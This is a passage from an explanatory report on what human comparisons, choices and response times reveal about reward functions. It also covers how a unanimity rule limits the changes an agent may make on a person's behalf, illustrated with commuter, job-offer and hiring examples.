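Asking people to compare stretches of a route of any length, including a single step with no step at all, settles even more. By Theorem 3.8, these comparisons leave open only the rewards of impossible steps. A stretch with no steps has a return of 0, so a step that a commuter prefers to it 73 per cent of the time is worth 1. This fixes even the constant that the second commuter's record left open. Such questions would also distinguish the two gym members who behaved identically, although one values the benefits of exercise at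 30 and the other at nothing. An observer could ask each whether she would like the benefits by themselves, an option that the gym never offers.

That result depends on questions that are hard to answer as intended. Someone asked to compare a walk to the station with "nothing" will probably imagine an alternative, such as staying at home, which has a worth of its own. Their answers would then measure the difference in worth between the walk and staying at home, and the constant would again be undetermined.

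### Why mistakes are informative

If someone picks one trip over another 90 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap in reward between them at ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If she picks it 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.4. Someone who never makes a mistake would pick the better trip every time whether the gap was 2.2 or 0.4, so her answers show which trip is better but not by how much. This is also why an observer learned more from the softmax commuter than from the perfect one.

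Order alone is not enough for decisions under risk, as the example of the gamble and the sure outcome showed. Someone's ranking of three outcomes might fit both the rewards (0, 1, 10) and the rewards (0, 9, 10), but an even gamble between the worst and the best, worth 5, beats the middle outcome only under the first. With Bradley–Terry noise, she would pick the middle outcome over the worst 73 per cent of the time under the first and more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the second.

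In practice, the observer can measure a gap from the mistakes only if it is not much larger than the noise. If she picks one trip 90 times out of 100, the observer can estimate the gap at about 1.5 to 2.9. If she picks it all 100 times, the observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at least 3.5, but can't set an upper limit. The theorems also need many answers about the same pair, but many data sets contain only a few.

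Perfect answers can reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the questions compare sequences of outcomes. With γ = 0.9, getting the middle outcome twice is worth 1.9 under (0, 1, 10) and 17.1 under (0, 9, 10), while getting the best and then the worst is worth 10 under both. Her ranking of these two sequences shows which rewards are right. Some environments allow enough such sequences to determine the rewards except for their scale, and others allow none, so Skalse and colleagues could give only upper and lower limits on how much perfect comparisons reveal.

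Choices between lotteries work in every environment (Theorem 3.12). An observer can offer a person a gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes, and vary the chance of the best until she is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. She will be indifferent at 10 per cent if she values the outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and at 90 per cent if she values them at 0, 9 and 10. Her choices don't need to be noisy, but the observer has to assume that she weighs probabilities correctly. If she treats a 10 per cent chance as 30 per cent, she will be indifferent at 10 per cent when she values the middle outcome at 3, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she values it at 1.

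| What the person answers | What stays open, apart from steps she can never take or reach |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for whole trips | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches | Nothing |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trips | At least the scale, and shaping with the same potential at every start |
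| Perfect comparisons of any stretches | At least the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of single steps and which of them are worth 0 |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trips | The scale, and shaping with the same potential at every start |

### When people attend to some pairs more than others

The rows on noisy comparisons rely on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens when people do not study every pair with equal care. In Xing's model, the log odds that a person picks one option over another are

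η + β × (gap in reward),

where β, which cannot be negative, is the attention she gives to that pair, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer response. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair. Xing bases the formula on an economic theory in which information is costly and people buy only as much as seems worthwhile, but adopts it as an assumption.

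A 90 per cent preference might then come from a gap of 2.2 and an attention of 1, from a gap of 22 and an attention of 0.1, or from a gap of −1 and a default of 3.2 favouring the worse option. Xing proves that if defaults are unrestricted, every reward function fits every set of comparisons. If the observer rules out defaults but lets attention vary between pairs, every reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair fits. Noisy answers then give only the same information as perfect ones, and (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) again fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the corresponding result for behaviour.

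An even split between two responses may therefore mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a mistake few people noticed. More votes from equally inattentive people do not distinguish these cases. Low attention also increases the number of answers needed to learn which option is better. Under Xing's bound, an observer who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time about a known gap of 1 needs at least 4 answers at an attention of 1, and about 325 at 0.1.

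Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons gives scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

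This failure can be detected in the data. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts 2.4 for A over C, but the observed figure is 0.4. Xing proves that a single set of rewards fits the data if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop like the one from A to B to C and back to A. But rewards can pass this test and still be wrong. If people like a familiar format, and every response in that format gains the same default advantage, the log odds still sum to zero and the fitted rewards include that advantage.

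Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the responses of different language models, using 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds came from loops that no scores can represent. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty. The excess is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many prompts and many people, and differences in taste could create loops even if everyone paid attention. So the data are evidence against a single exact score for each model, but only weak evidence that inattention is the cause.

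Response times may add information about the size of a difference that choices lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other, is known. People differed sixfold in how strongly their answers followed the gap. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when there was no gap and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

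In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train reward models on response times. They rank each person's comparisons from quickest to slowest, which removes differences in speed between people, and fit rewards that give the quicker comparisons larger gaps. If someone picks the best outcome over the middle one faster than she picks the middle over the worst, that favours (0, 1, 10) over (0, 9, 10). In tests with simulated response times, their method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

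The method relies on a second model of choice, which assumes that within each group a quicker answer means a stronger preference. But a labeller who misses a hidden flaw may also answer quickly, and the method would then count her oversight as a strong preference.

### When labellers disagree or mislead

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents this by letting the reward for a response vary from one judgement to the next. Each response's reward follows a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The chance that one response is preferred depends on the gap between the two means divided by the combined spread, so a 90 per cent preference implies a gap of 1.8 if both spreads are 1, and 3.6 if both are 2. The paper also shows that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying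 all means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged.

Their remedy is to also ask whether each response, judged by itself, is better than a low standard and whether it is better than a high one. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high one is 1. Two responses each pass the high standard half the time, but one passes the low standard 84 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent. Both must have a mean of 1, because each is judged to be above 1 half the time. The first has a spread of 1 and the second a spread of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two such standards, or anchors, always identify both the mean and the spread, provided that rewards are normally distributed and the standards mean the same thing for every response.

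The experiments took the answers to these questions from the scores of an existing reward model or a language-model judge, cut at two levels, rather than from people. With a small Llama model trained on one set of human comparisons, anchors from a language-model judge raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7 per cent for plain Bradley–Terry to 80.4. On another benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy was lower with the anchors (58.2 per cent) than without them (59.3). The gains on RewardBench are consistent across data sets, but some of them may come from information about response quality in the judge's scores rather than from determining the means and spreads.

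Some labellers may give reliably wrong answers. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each labeller a trust number that multiplies the difference in reward between the options. A labeller with positive trust tends to pick the better option, one with zero trust guesses, and one with negative trust tends to pick the worse option, so an observer can learn from her by reversing her answers. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if labellers' comparisons overlap enough, the answers identify the rewards up to an added constant and a multiplier. The multiplier can be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust number leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversed pair in behaviour.

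Their algorithm chooses between the two versions by majority. It starts with all rewards equal and everyone trusted equally, so the larger group sets the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable labellers and one who answered in reverse, it always found the right version, but with one reliable labeller and three who reversed, it never did. Only the direction is in doubt, so a single comparison whose true answer the observer already knew would settle it in both cases, but that would be evidence from outside the labellers' answers.

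### Comparisons that never cross topics

People training language models compare responses to the same prompt, so they rarely compare a poem with medical advice. In Xing's proof, two sets of scores that fit the same comparisons can differ by a separate constant for each group of options that the comparisons connect. If no comparisons connect the two, a reward model could therefore rate every poem 100 points above all medical advice and still fit the data. This doesn't affect a choice between two poems, but it matters to a developer who averages scores over prompts or uses them to decide where a model most needs work. By the same reasoning, each prompt has its own scale in the model of Fang and colleagues, so their anchors also hold responses to different prompts to common standards.

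When the labellers' reliability is unknown, each topic could also have its own reward direction. If every labeller judged only her own topic, the observer could reverse one topic's rewards and the trust placed in its labeller without changing anything else. Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated labeller separate pairs, a case their theorem does not cover. Their method worked because they computed all rewards from the same 16 features with one set of weights. This assumption, rather than the comparisons, linked the topics, so what the method learned from one labeller carried over to the others.

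A labeller can also refuse to rank two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* allows the answer "incomparable" and assumes that the person has several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for safety. The chance that she prefers one trip to another grows with the sum of the gaps across these functions, and the chance that she calls them incomparable grows with how much the gaps differ. If the number of functions is known, each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the pairs are varied enough, her answers identify the sum of the functions. No record of plain preferences could reveal this sum for the woman who weighed her career against a quiet life. The observer can learn it here because the paper assumes that preference depends on an unweighted sum.

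Even apart from the scale of the conflict between the separate functions, the answers don't fully determine them. With two functions, the answers don't show which is which, and with three, infinitely many sets fit. For example, gaps of (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1.73, −1.73) have the same sum and spread, so they produce the same answers. But the first describes a trip that is better in one respect and worse in two, while the second describes a trip that is better in one, worse in one and the same in the third.

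### Answers and actions together

An observer can also combine answers with behaviour. By Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues, two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But an observer with unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trips, at a known noise level, would learn nothing more by watching a softmax commuter in the same environment, because the comparisons already contain all the information in her behaviour.

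Perfect comparisons and softmax behaviour, by contrast, each exclude something that the other leaves open. Suppose the taxi is worth 9 and her behaviour on ordinary mornings implies that 0.9x + 0.1y = 10, where x is the worth of arriving on time by train and y of arriving late. Her behaviour alone is consistent with preferring to be late. If she also says, without error, that an on-time train is better than the taxi and the taxi better than a late train, then y must be below 9 and x above 10.1. This shrinks the set but does not settle which option is better after the timetable change, because the train is better if y is above 7.75 and the taxi if it is below. The theorem guarantees some reduction in ambiguity, but not a particular amount, or enough to settle a given decision. It also does not guarantee that the set shrinks for every person, since the reward functions that the second source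 separates may not be among those that fit her.

The theorem also assumes that both choice models are correct. Questions add information when they offer a comparison that a person's circumstances don't, such as a late train beside a punctual one, or a gamble with chosen odds. They add much less when the obstacle is the person's own errors or habits rather than the options available to her. Someone who overlooks a flaw when she chooses a product will probably overlook it when she compares two descriptions of the product. Someone who takes the train from habit may also call it the better option from habit, and asking her more often will make the observer more confident in the same mistake.

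The remedies that worked in the 2025 and 2026 studies all added a common standard, a trusted majority, or response times, not just more comparisons. When answers and actions conflict, no single reward function fits both under the assumed choice models. A commuter who says she would be happier cycling but drives every day may be misreporting her wishes or failing to act on them. The observer has to decide which record to correct before the two together can narrow the set of reward functions.

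## How restrictive a rule of unanimity remains

Several reward functions may still fit after an observer has collected all the available answers and actions. An agent that follows the unanimity rule can then make only changes that none of these functions ranks below the status quo. Depending on the choice model and the environments observed, the rule may allow everything the agent would do if it knew the person's reward function, or no change at all.

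The verdicts on the commuters and on the six situations below are this report's own, reached by applying the rule to the definitions and theorems in the papers on identifiability. None of those papers works out what the rule permits in each situation.

### Why the list of endorsed changes grows

The rule endorses a change if its smallest gain in return across the admissible reward functions is zero or more and at least one gain is positive. Evidence that removes reward functions can raise the smallest gain but can't lower it, so the rule will still endorse the change unless the gain is zero under every remaining function. For example, suppose the commuter who takes the train every day starts to take the bus on some days. An observer who assumes that she always takes the best option infers that the two are equally good. The rule then stops endorsing a change from bus to train, and she loses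 nothing by that.

The list grows in jumps, because a change stays blocked until every reward function that ranks it below the status quo has been removed. In Lazzati and Metelli's driving example, the admissible functions put Alice's preference for steering right over steering left anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The rule therefore blocks a change from left to right, and would still block it if more evidence raised the lower figure to −0.01.

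All of this assumes that evidence removes reward functions. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which keeps conflicting records, new evidence adds rankings and the list gets shorter.

### What the commuters' records permit

Suppose a planner arranges travel for someone who currently goes by car. The planner's evidence is that she always took the train on days when she chose for herself, and the planner assumes that she takes the best option. The rule endorses moving her from the car to the train, because no admissible function ranks the train below the car. It doesn't endorse moving her to the bus, because some admissible functions rank the bus below the car. If she takes the bus on a single day without trains, that choice rules out those functions and the rule endorses the bus as well.

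Three options allow six possible switches from one to another, and three of these are improvements for a person who strictly ranks the options. The table shows how many switches the rule endorses under different records. The last column covers a switch from alternating between train and car to taking the bus every day.

| What the planner knows | Switches the rule endorses | Bus daily, instead of train and car alternately |
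|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Blocked |
| She takes the train daily and always takes the best option | Car to train, bus to train | Blocked |
| The same, and she took the bus on a day without trains | Car to train, bus to train, car to bus | Blocked |
| She takes the train on 60, the bus on 30 and the car on 10 per cent of days, as a softmax demonstrator with noise level 1 | Car to train, bus to train, car to bus | Endorsed |

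After the day without trains, the planner can make every single switch that someone who knew her order of preference would make. But the order alone does not determine the last column, because the bus could be almost as good as the train or hardly better than the car. The softmax record does determine it. On a scale where the car is worth 0, the bus is worth 1.10 and alternating between train and car averages 0.90.

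### A demonstrator who always takes the best option

If an observer assumes that a person always takes the best option, the admissible reward functions are those that rank her own behaviour highest. No change to her behaviour can rank higher under any of them, so no change satisfies the unanimity rule.

The unanimity rule endorses only changes that take time away from other things and give it to what the demonstrator does. Kim and colleagues write the admissible set in terms of occupancy. If d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy, a reward function r is admissible when r · (d_E − d) ≥ 0 for the occupancy d of every available policy. The rule endorses a change from d₀ to d₁ only if r · (d₁ − d₀) ≥ 0 follows from those inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, this requires d₁ − d₀ to be a nonnegative multiple of d_E − d for some available d. For example, if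 the demonstrator always takes the train and someone else travels by car on three days a week and by bus on two, the planner may turn any of those days into train days, but may not turn a car day into a bus day.

An agent in this position does no better than one that copies her, mistakes included.

### What a softmax record adds

The reward functions that fit a softmax demonstrator with a known noise level differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. In the same environment, neither changes the difference in return between two policies, so following the unanimity rule is the same as maximising any one of these functions.

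The agent may now improve on the demonstrator. On the scale where the car is worth 0, the second commuter's own mixture of train, bus and car averages 1.40, while the train is worth 1.79. Putting her on the train every day satisfies the rule.

That verdict treats her bus and car trips as mistakes, but we can't confirm this from the record. Under the two justifications for the softmax formula that Kang describes, she either responds to passing circumstances, such as rain, or gets a bonus for varied choices. If we count the bonus, or the benefit of suiting her choice to the weather, her mixture is worth ln 10 ≈ 2.30. She would then lose 0.51 a day by making a change that is an improvement under every admissible reward function. Her choices are the same under all three interpretations, so the planner has to decide on other grounds whether she is making mistakes.

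With limited data, the planner can apply the rule to every statistically plausible reward function. More days of data on the same choice then do help. After 20 days, the plausible gap between train and bus ranges from about −0.3 to 1.7, so the rule blocks the switch from bus to train. After about 40 days, the whole range is above zero, so the switch satisfies the rule.

### When the environment changes

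If the agent acts under new dynamics, however, the potentials no longer cancel at steps whose probabilities have changed. Each such step leaves a remainder equal to γ times the difference between the average potential of the next state under the old probabilities and under the new ones. Two policies that visit the changed steps equally often collect the same remainders, so all the admissible functions still rank them the same way. The same holds for redistribution, which affects average rewards only at the changed steps. If one policy visits a changed step more often, the remainders can usually have either sign and any size, and the rule then ranks neither policy above the other.

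Consider again the commuter who can drive to work or walk to the station, and whose station is shut on some mornings during a strike. Once she is on an open platform, the rule still endorses the train over the taxi, because nothing about that choice has changed. It no longer ranks walking against driving. If the station is shut on a share p of mornings and b is the reward for boarding, the advantage of walking and then boarding over driving is

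1 − 0.9 × p × b,

and her ordinary record doesn't determine b.

Limiting the rewards restores part of the ranking. If b lies between 0 and 10, walking is at least as good as driving under every admissible function when the station is shut on at most one morning in nine. If it is shut more often, some admissible functions favour driving and others favour walking, so under the unanimity rule she keeps doing whatever she did before.

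Behaviour in a second, sufficiently different environment restores the complete ranking. Her choices during the month of strikes showed that b is 10, so the planner knows that she should walk if the station is shut on fewer than one morning in nine and drive if it is shut on more. For a person who always takes the best option, the experiments that Amin and Singh describe also restore the complete ranking, because they leave only the scale of the rewards and an added constant unknown. Neither affects which of two policies is better when everything is observed on one scale and the process never ends.

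### Unknown choice models and incomplete values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour excludes no reward function if the observer assumes no choice model. The unanimity rule then endorses no change that affects what happens. Suppose a change moves the occupancy from d₀ to a different d₁. The reward function that gives each state and action the reward d₀ − d₁ is admissible, and under it the gain is minus the sum of the squared differences between d₀ and d₁, which is negative.

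A rule of unanimity can endorse some switches even if the observer knows the choice model only in part. When the observer allowed for a train habit of unknown strength in the second commuter, the rule would still endorse a switch from car to bus, but no switch between train and bus.

If a person's values are a set, more evidence can lengthen the list of endorsed changes only until it contains every change that her whole set endorses. The woman with three job offers, one of which might come with £500 more, judged them by her career and by a quiet life. Of the twelve possible switches between the four jobs, the rule endorses only the £500 rise in the city. If her values were narrower, and gave her career a weight of between 0.3 and 0.7, it would also endorse a move from the suburb to the better-paid city job, but no evidence about her could add a third switch. Karni and Vierø (2021), in *Comparative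 Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are, and ways to elicit them that give people a reason to answer truthfully. With such a measure, an observer might learn how much of the agent's restraint would remain however much evidence it gathered.

### Bewley's inertia

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) models a person who follows the unanimity rule. She prefers one gamble to another only if it does better at every probability she considers possible. This leaves many pairs of gambles unranked, so Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps to the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. Hill (2018) lists this theory and a 2005 model by Masatlioglu and Ok as uses of incomplete preferences to explain why people stick to the status quo.

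Bewley writes that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality". It is an extra assumption, and someone who moved between two unranked options would not be acting against her preferences. He defends inertia as consistent with rationality and as a way to prevent a particular kind of loss. Without it, the woman could leave the better-paid city job for the village job, since she ranks neither above the other, and then take the lower-paid city job for the same reason. She would have lost £500 a year in two steps that each seemed permissible. Under inertia she never takes the first step. Every change she does accept is better by all her standards, so no series of changes can lead her back to where she began with less money.

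Her final job depends on her starting job and on the order of the offers. Two people with the same preferences may stay in different jobs permanently. Bewley accepts that his theory can't predict such choices, and suspects that the indeterminacy is real.

The status quo is not obvious for someone who plans ahead, and Bewley offers three definitions. In the first, new options come as a complete surprise, and the status quo is the plan she had before. In the second, she expects new options but uses them only if every plan that ignores them is worse. He proves that such a plan can also be one that no other plan beats, as long as the new options are independent of the rest of her life. In the third, she makes only rough plans because no one can plan for everything, and she changes them only when a change looks like an improvement at the time.

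He also shows how inertia can leave someone worse off. A person will earn 3 if times are bad and 5 if they are good, and thinks the chance of bad times is between one in six and one in three. She can borrow now without interest, and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of one plus what she spends. She borrows 2, and no other amount would be better at every probability in her range. Later, someone offers insurance that pays her 2 in bad times for every 1 she pays in good times. It is worth buying if the chance of bad times is one in three but not if it is one in six, so she declines. But if she had planned from the start to borrow a little more and buy the insurance, she would have been better off at every probability in her range.

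An agent that checks each change separately can make the same mistake. Suppose one change adds 1 to the woman's career and takes 0.5 from her quiet life, and another does the reverse. The rule blocks each change alone but endorses the pair, because together they add 0.5 to both. Similarly, it does not endorse moving her from the suburb to either the lower-paid city job or the village job, but it endorses a coin toss between those two jobs. How much an agent may do therefore depends on both the evidence and whether the agent can propose packages and lotteries.

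### Hiring a sales manager

Robust ordinal regression, a method for business decisions, is based on this growth of the list as answers accumulate. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) starts with options scored on several criteria. A manager compares a few options he knows well, and the method considers every reward function that agrees with his comparisons and is a sum of non-decreasing functions, one for each criterion. In the "necessary" ranking, option a is at least as good as option b if every such function gives a at least as much reward as b. A linear program checks this by finding the smallest value of a's reward minus b's, which must be zero or more.

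With no comparisons, the necessary ranking holds only between options where one scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. Greco and colleagues show that each comparison not already implied by the ranking adds at least one pair to it and removes none.

Their one example is a firm choosing an international sales manager from 15 candidates, each scored from 0 to 100 on sales experience, international experience and human qualities. The paper gives the scores and draws the rankings but reports no simulations. A count from the scores shows that they alone settle 23 of the 105 pairs of candidates.

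The chief executive has interviewed four people. He finds Ferret and Frechet equally good, puts Fourny below them, and puts Fleichman below Fourny. Together with the candidates' scores, these judgments settle 34 pairs, including eight that he never compared and that the scores alone did not settle. For example, Calvet scores higher than Fourny on every criterion, so Calvet must be better than Fleichman. When he adds, with less confidence, that Martin ranks between Frechet and Fourny, the number rises to 38. In one of the new pairs, Petron ranks above Psorgos, though he has mentioned neither of them.

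| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 |
| Petron | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Psorgos | 16 | 9 | 0 |

Martin's lead over Fourny means that raising human qualities from 12 to 73 outweighs losing 25 points of sales experience and a little international experience. Petron's advantage in human qualities covers that whole range, and the sales experience Petron gives up is only part of what Martin lacks relative to Fourny. The inference that Petron ranks higher is valid only if each criterion contributes separately to a total score. If sales experience mattered more in people with good human qualities, the inference would fail, and the method would have ranked the pair only because it assumed additivity.

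The answers also did little to help the chief executive decide. Before he gave any, the scores had ruled out nine of the 15 candidates, because for each of them someone else was at least as good on every criterion. The other six could still have been the best choice, and all six remained after his answers, although the number of ranked pairs had grown from 23 to 38. Most of the people he compared had already been ruled out. An answer about Calvet and Ferret would probably have helped him more than several about Fleichman.

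Greco and colleagues let the manager say how confident he is in each answer. The method produces one ranking from his most confident answers and another, with more pairs, from all of them, so he can see which comparisons depend on the answers he is less sure of. If his answers contradict each other, no reward function fits them all, and the method finds the smallest groups of answers whose removal would allow one to fit. Removing answers enlarges the set of functions again, so the resulting ranking can include fewer pairs.

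### Improving on the demonstrator

An agent can also use a demonstrator as its status quo without assuming that her behaviour is the best. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The observer therefore knows that more of each feature is no worse, but not how much each one matters. Syed and Schapire's method looks for the policy whose smallest advantage over the demonstrator, across all such weights, is largest.

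They treat the search as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game, v*, is the largest advantage over the expert that the agent can guarantee. It is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy is at least as good as the expert's, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same whichever player moves first. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert, v* is positive, and the agent beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

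Suppose a commuter usually takes a bus that scores 0.5 for punctuality and 0.4 for comfort. A tram scores 0.6 for both, and a train scores 0.9 and 0.3. The rule blocks a switch to the train because the train is less comfortable than the bus. It endorses a switch to the tram, which gains at least 0.1 on each feature. Taking the train one day in six and the tram on the others averages 0.65 for punctuality and 0.55 for comfort. This gains 0.15 on each feature, the largest gain on both that any mix of the three can guarantee.

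Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy does well compared with the expert, raises the others, and repeats. At the end it randomly picks one of the policies it has found. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it. In the guarantee for an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, the same increase multiplies the number of rounds by about 20. That method tries to match the expert's features, so its policy performs close to the expert's level even when the expert performs badly.

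The improvement depends on knowing which way each feature counts. Syed and Schapire note that their method can represent features of unknown sign by including each one twice, once with a minus sign. But then any gain on a feature is a loss on its negative copy, so only policies with exactly the expert's features pass, and v* is zero. A commuter who might dislike comfort has to stay on the bus or choose an option with the same features.

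Assuming that she always takes the best option would have ruled out the tram in a different way. The tram is better than the bus under every allowed weighting, so none of them would explain why she takes the bus, and the set of admissible reward functions would be empty. Because Syed and Schapire don't assume that the expert is optimal, their agent can do more for her.

### What weaker rules give up

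Unanimity becomes stricter as the number of things a person might care about grows. If a change is equally likely to raise or lower each of k features, independently, it raises them all with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is one in eight for three features and about one in a thousand for ten. The scores of the 15 candidates on three criteria fit this pattern. One candidate should be better on all three in about a quarter of pairs, and this was true of 22 per cent.

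A small part of the admissible set can also block a change that would be better under nearly all of it. The commuter always takes the train. Her colleague has the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but takes the bus and is known to lose at most 0.1 by doing so. Someone with these rewards who now drives could lose at most 0.1 by switching to the bus and could gain up to 1. The rule still blocks the switch, because the bus ranks below the car in about 9 per cent of the admissible set.

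One remedy is to endorse a change if no admissible function counts it as a loss of more than, say, 0.1. Kim and colleagues prove a bound that supports this. If some mixture of the recorded demonstrators spends its time nearly as the best policy would, then no admissible function puts the best policy far below that function's optimum. The shortfall is at most the total difference in how the two spend their time plus the mixture's declared limit. An agent with that much tolerance could move from any status quo to the best policy. But if it compares each change with the situation left by the last one, the person could lose a full unit over ten changes. To prevent this, the agent would have to compare every change with the original status quo.

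A second remedy is to decide by the share of admissible functions that favour a change. That share depends on how one measures the set. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three reward functions remain, and they rank the options as train, bus, car; bus, car, train; and car, train, bus. Two of the three favour the train over the bus, two favour the bus over the car, and two favour the car over the train. An agent that followed the majority would never stop switching. Averaging the functions avoids the cycle but requires a prior over them and a fixed scale for each.

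Greco and colleagues define a far more permissive rule, the "possible" ranking, in which one option is at least as good as another if at least one admissible function gives it an equal or higher value. This ranking compares every pair, but it is not transitive. An agent that accepted every change it allows could move the woman from the better-paid city job to the village and then to the lower-paid city job, the loss that Bewley's inertia prevents.

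Minimising the worst-case loss, or regret, always produces a decision but does not take the status quo into account. When the rewards for train, bus and car were either (1, 0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5, 1), this rule selected the bus. Someone already taking the train would lose 0.5 by switching if the first candidate were right. Bewley contrasts his theory with a related model by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which people judge each option by its lowest expected value. Such people readily buy insurance that a person with inertia would refuse, and they readily leave a status quo that may have been better.

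Sometimes a planner can't keep the status quo. Suppose the trains stop for a day, and the planner has to send the commuter by bus or by car, knowing only that she always takes the train. The unanimity rule can't rank the two. Either choice could mean a loss of as much as 1 for her, and a coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.5. The planner would do better to ask her which she prefers.
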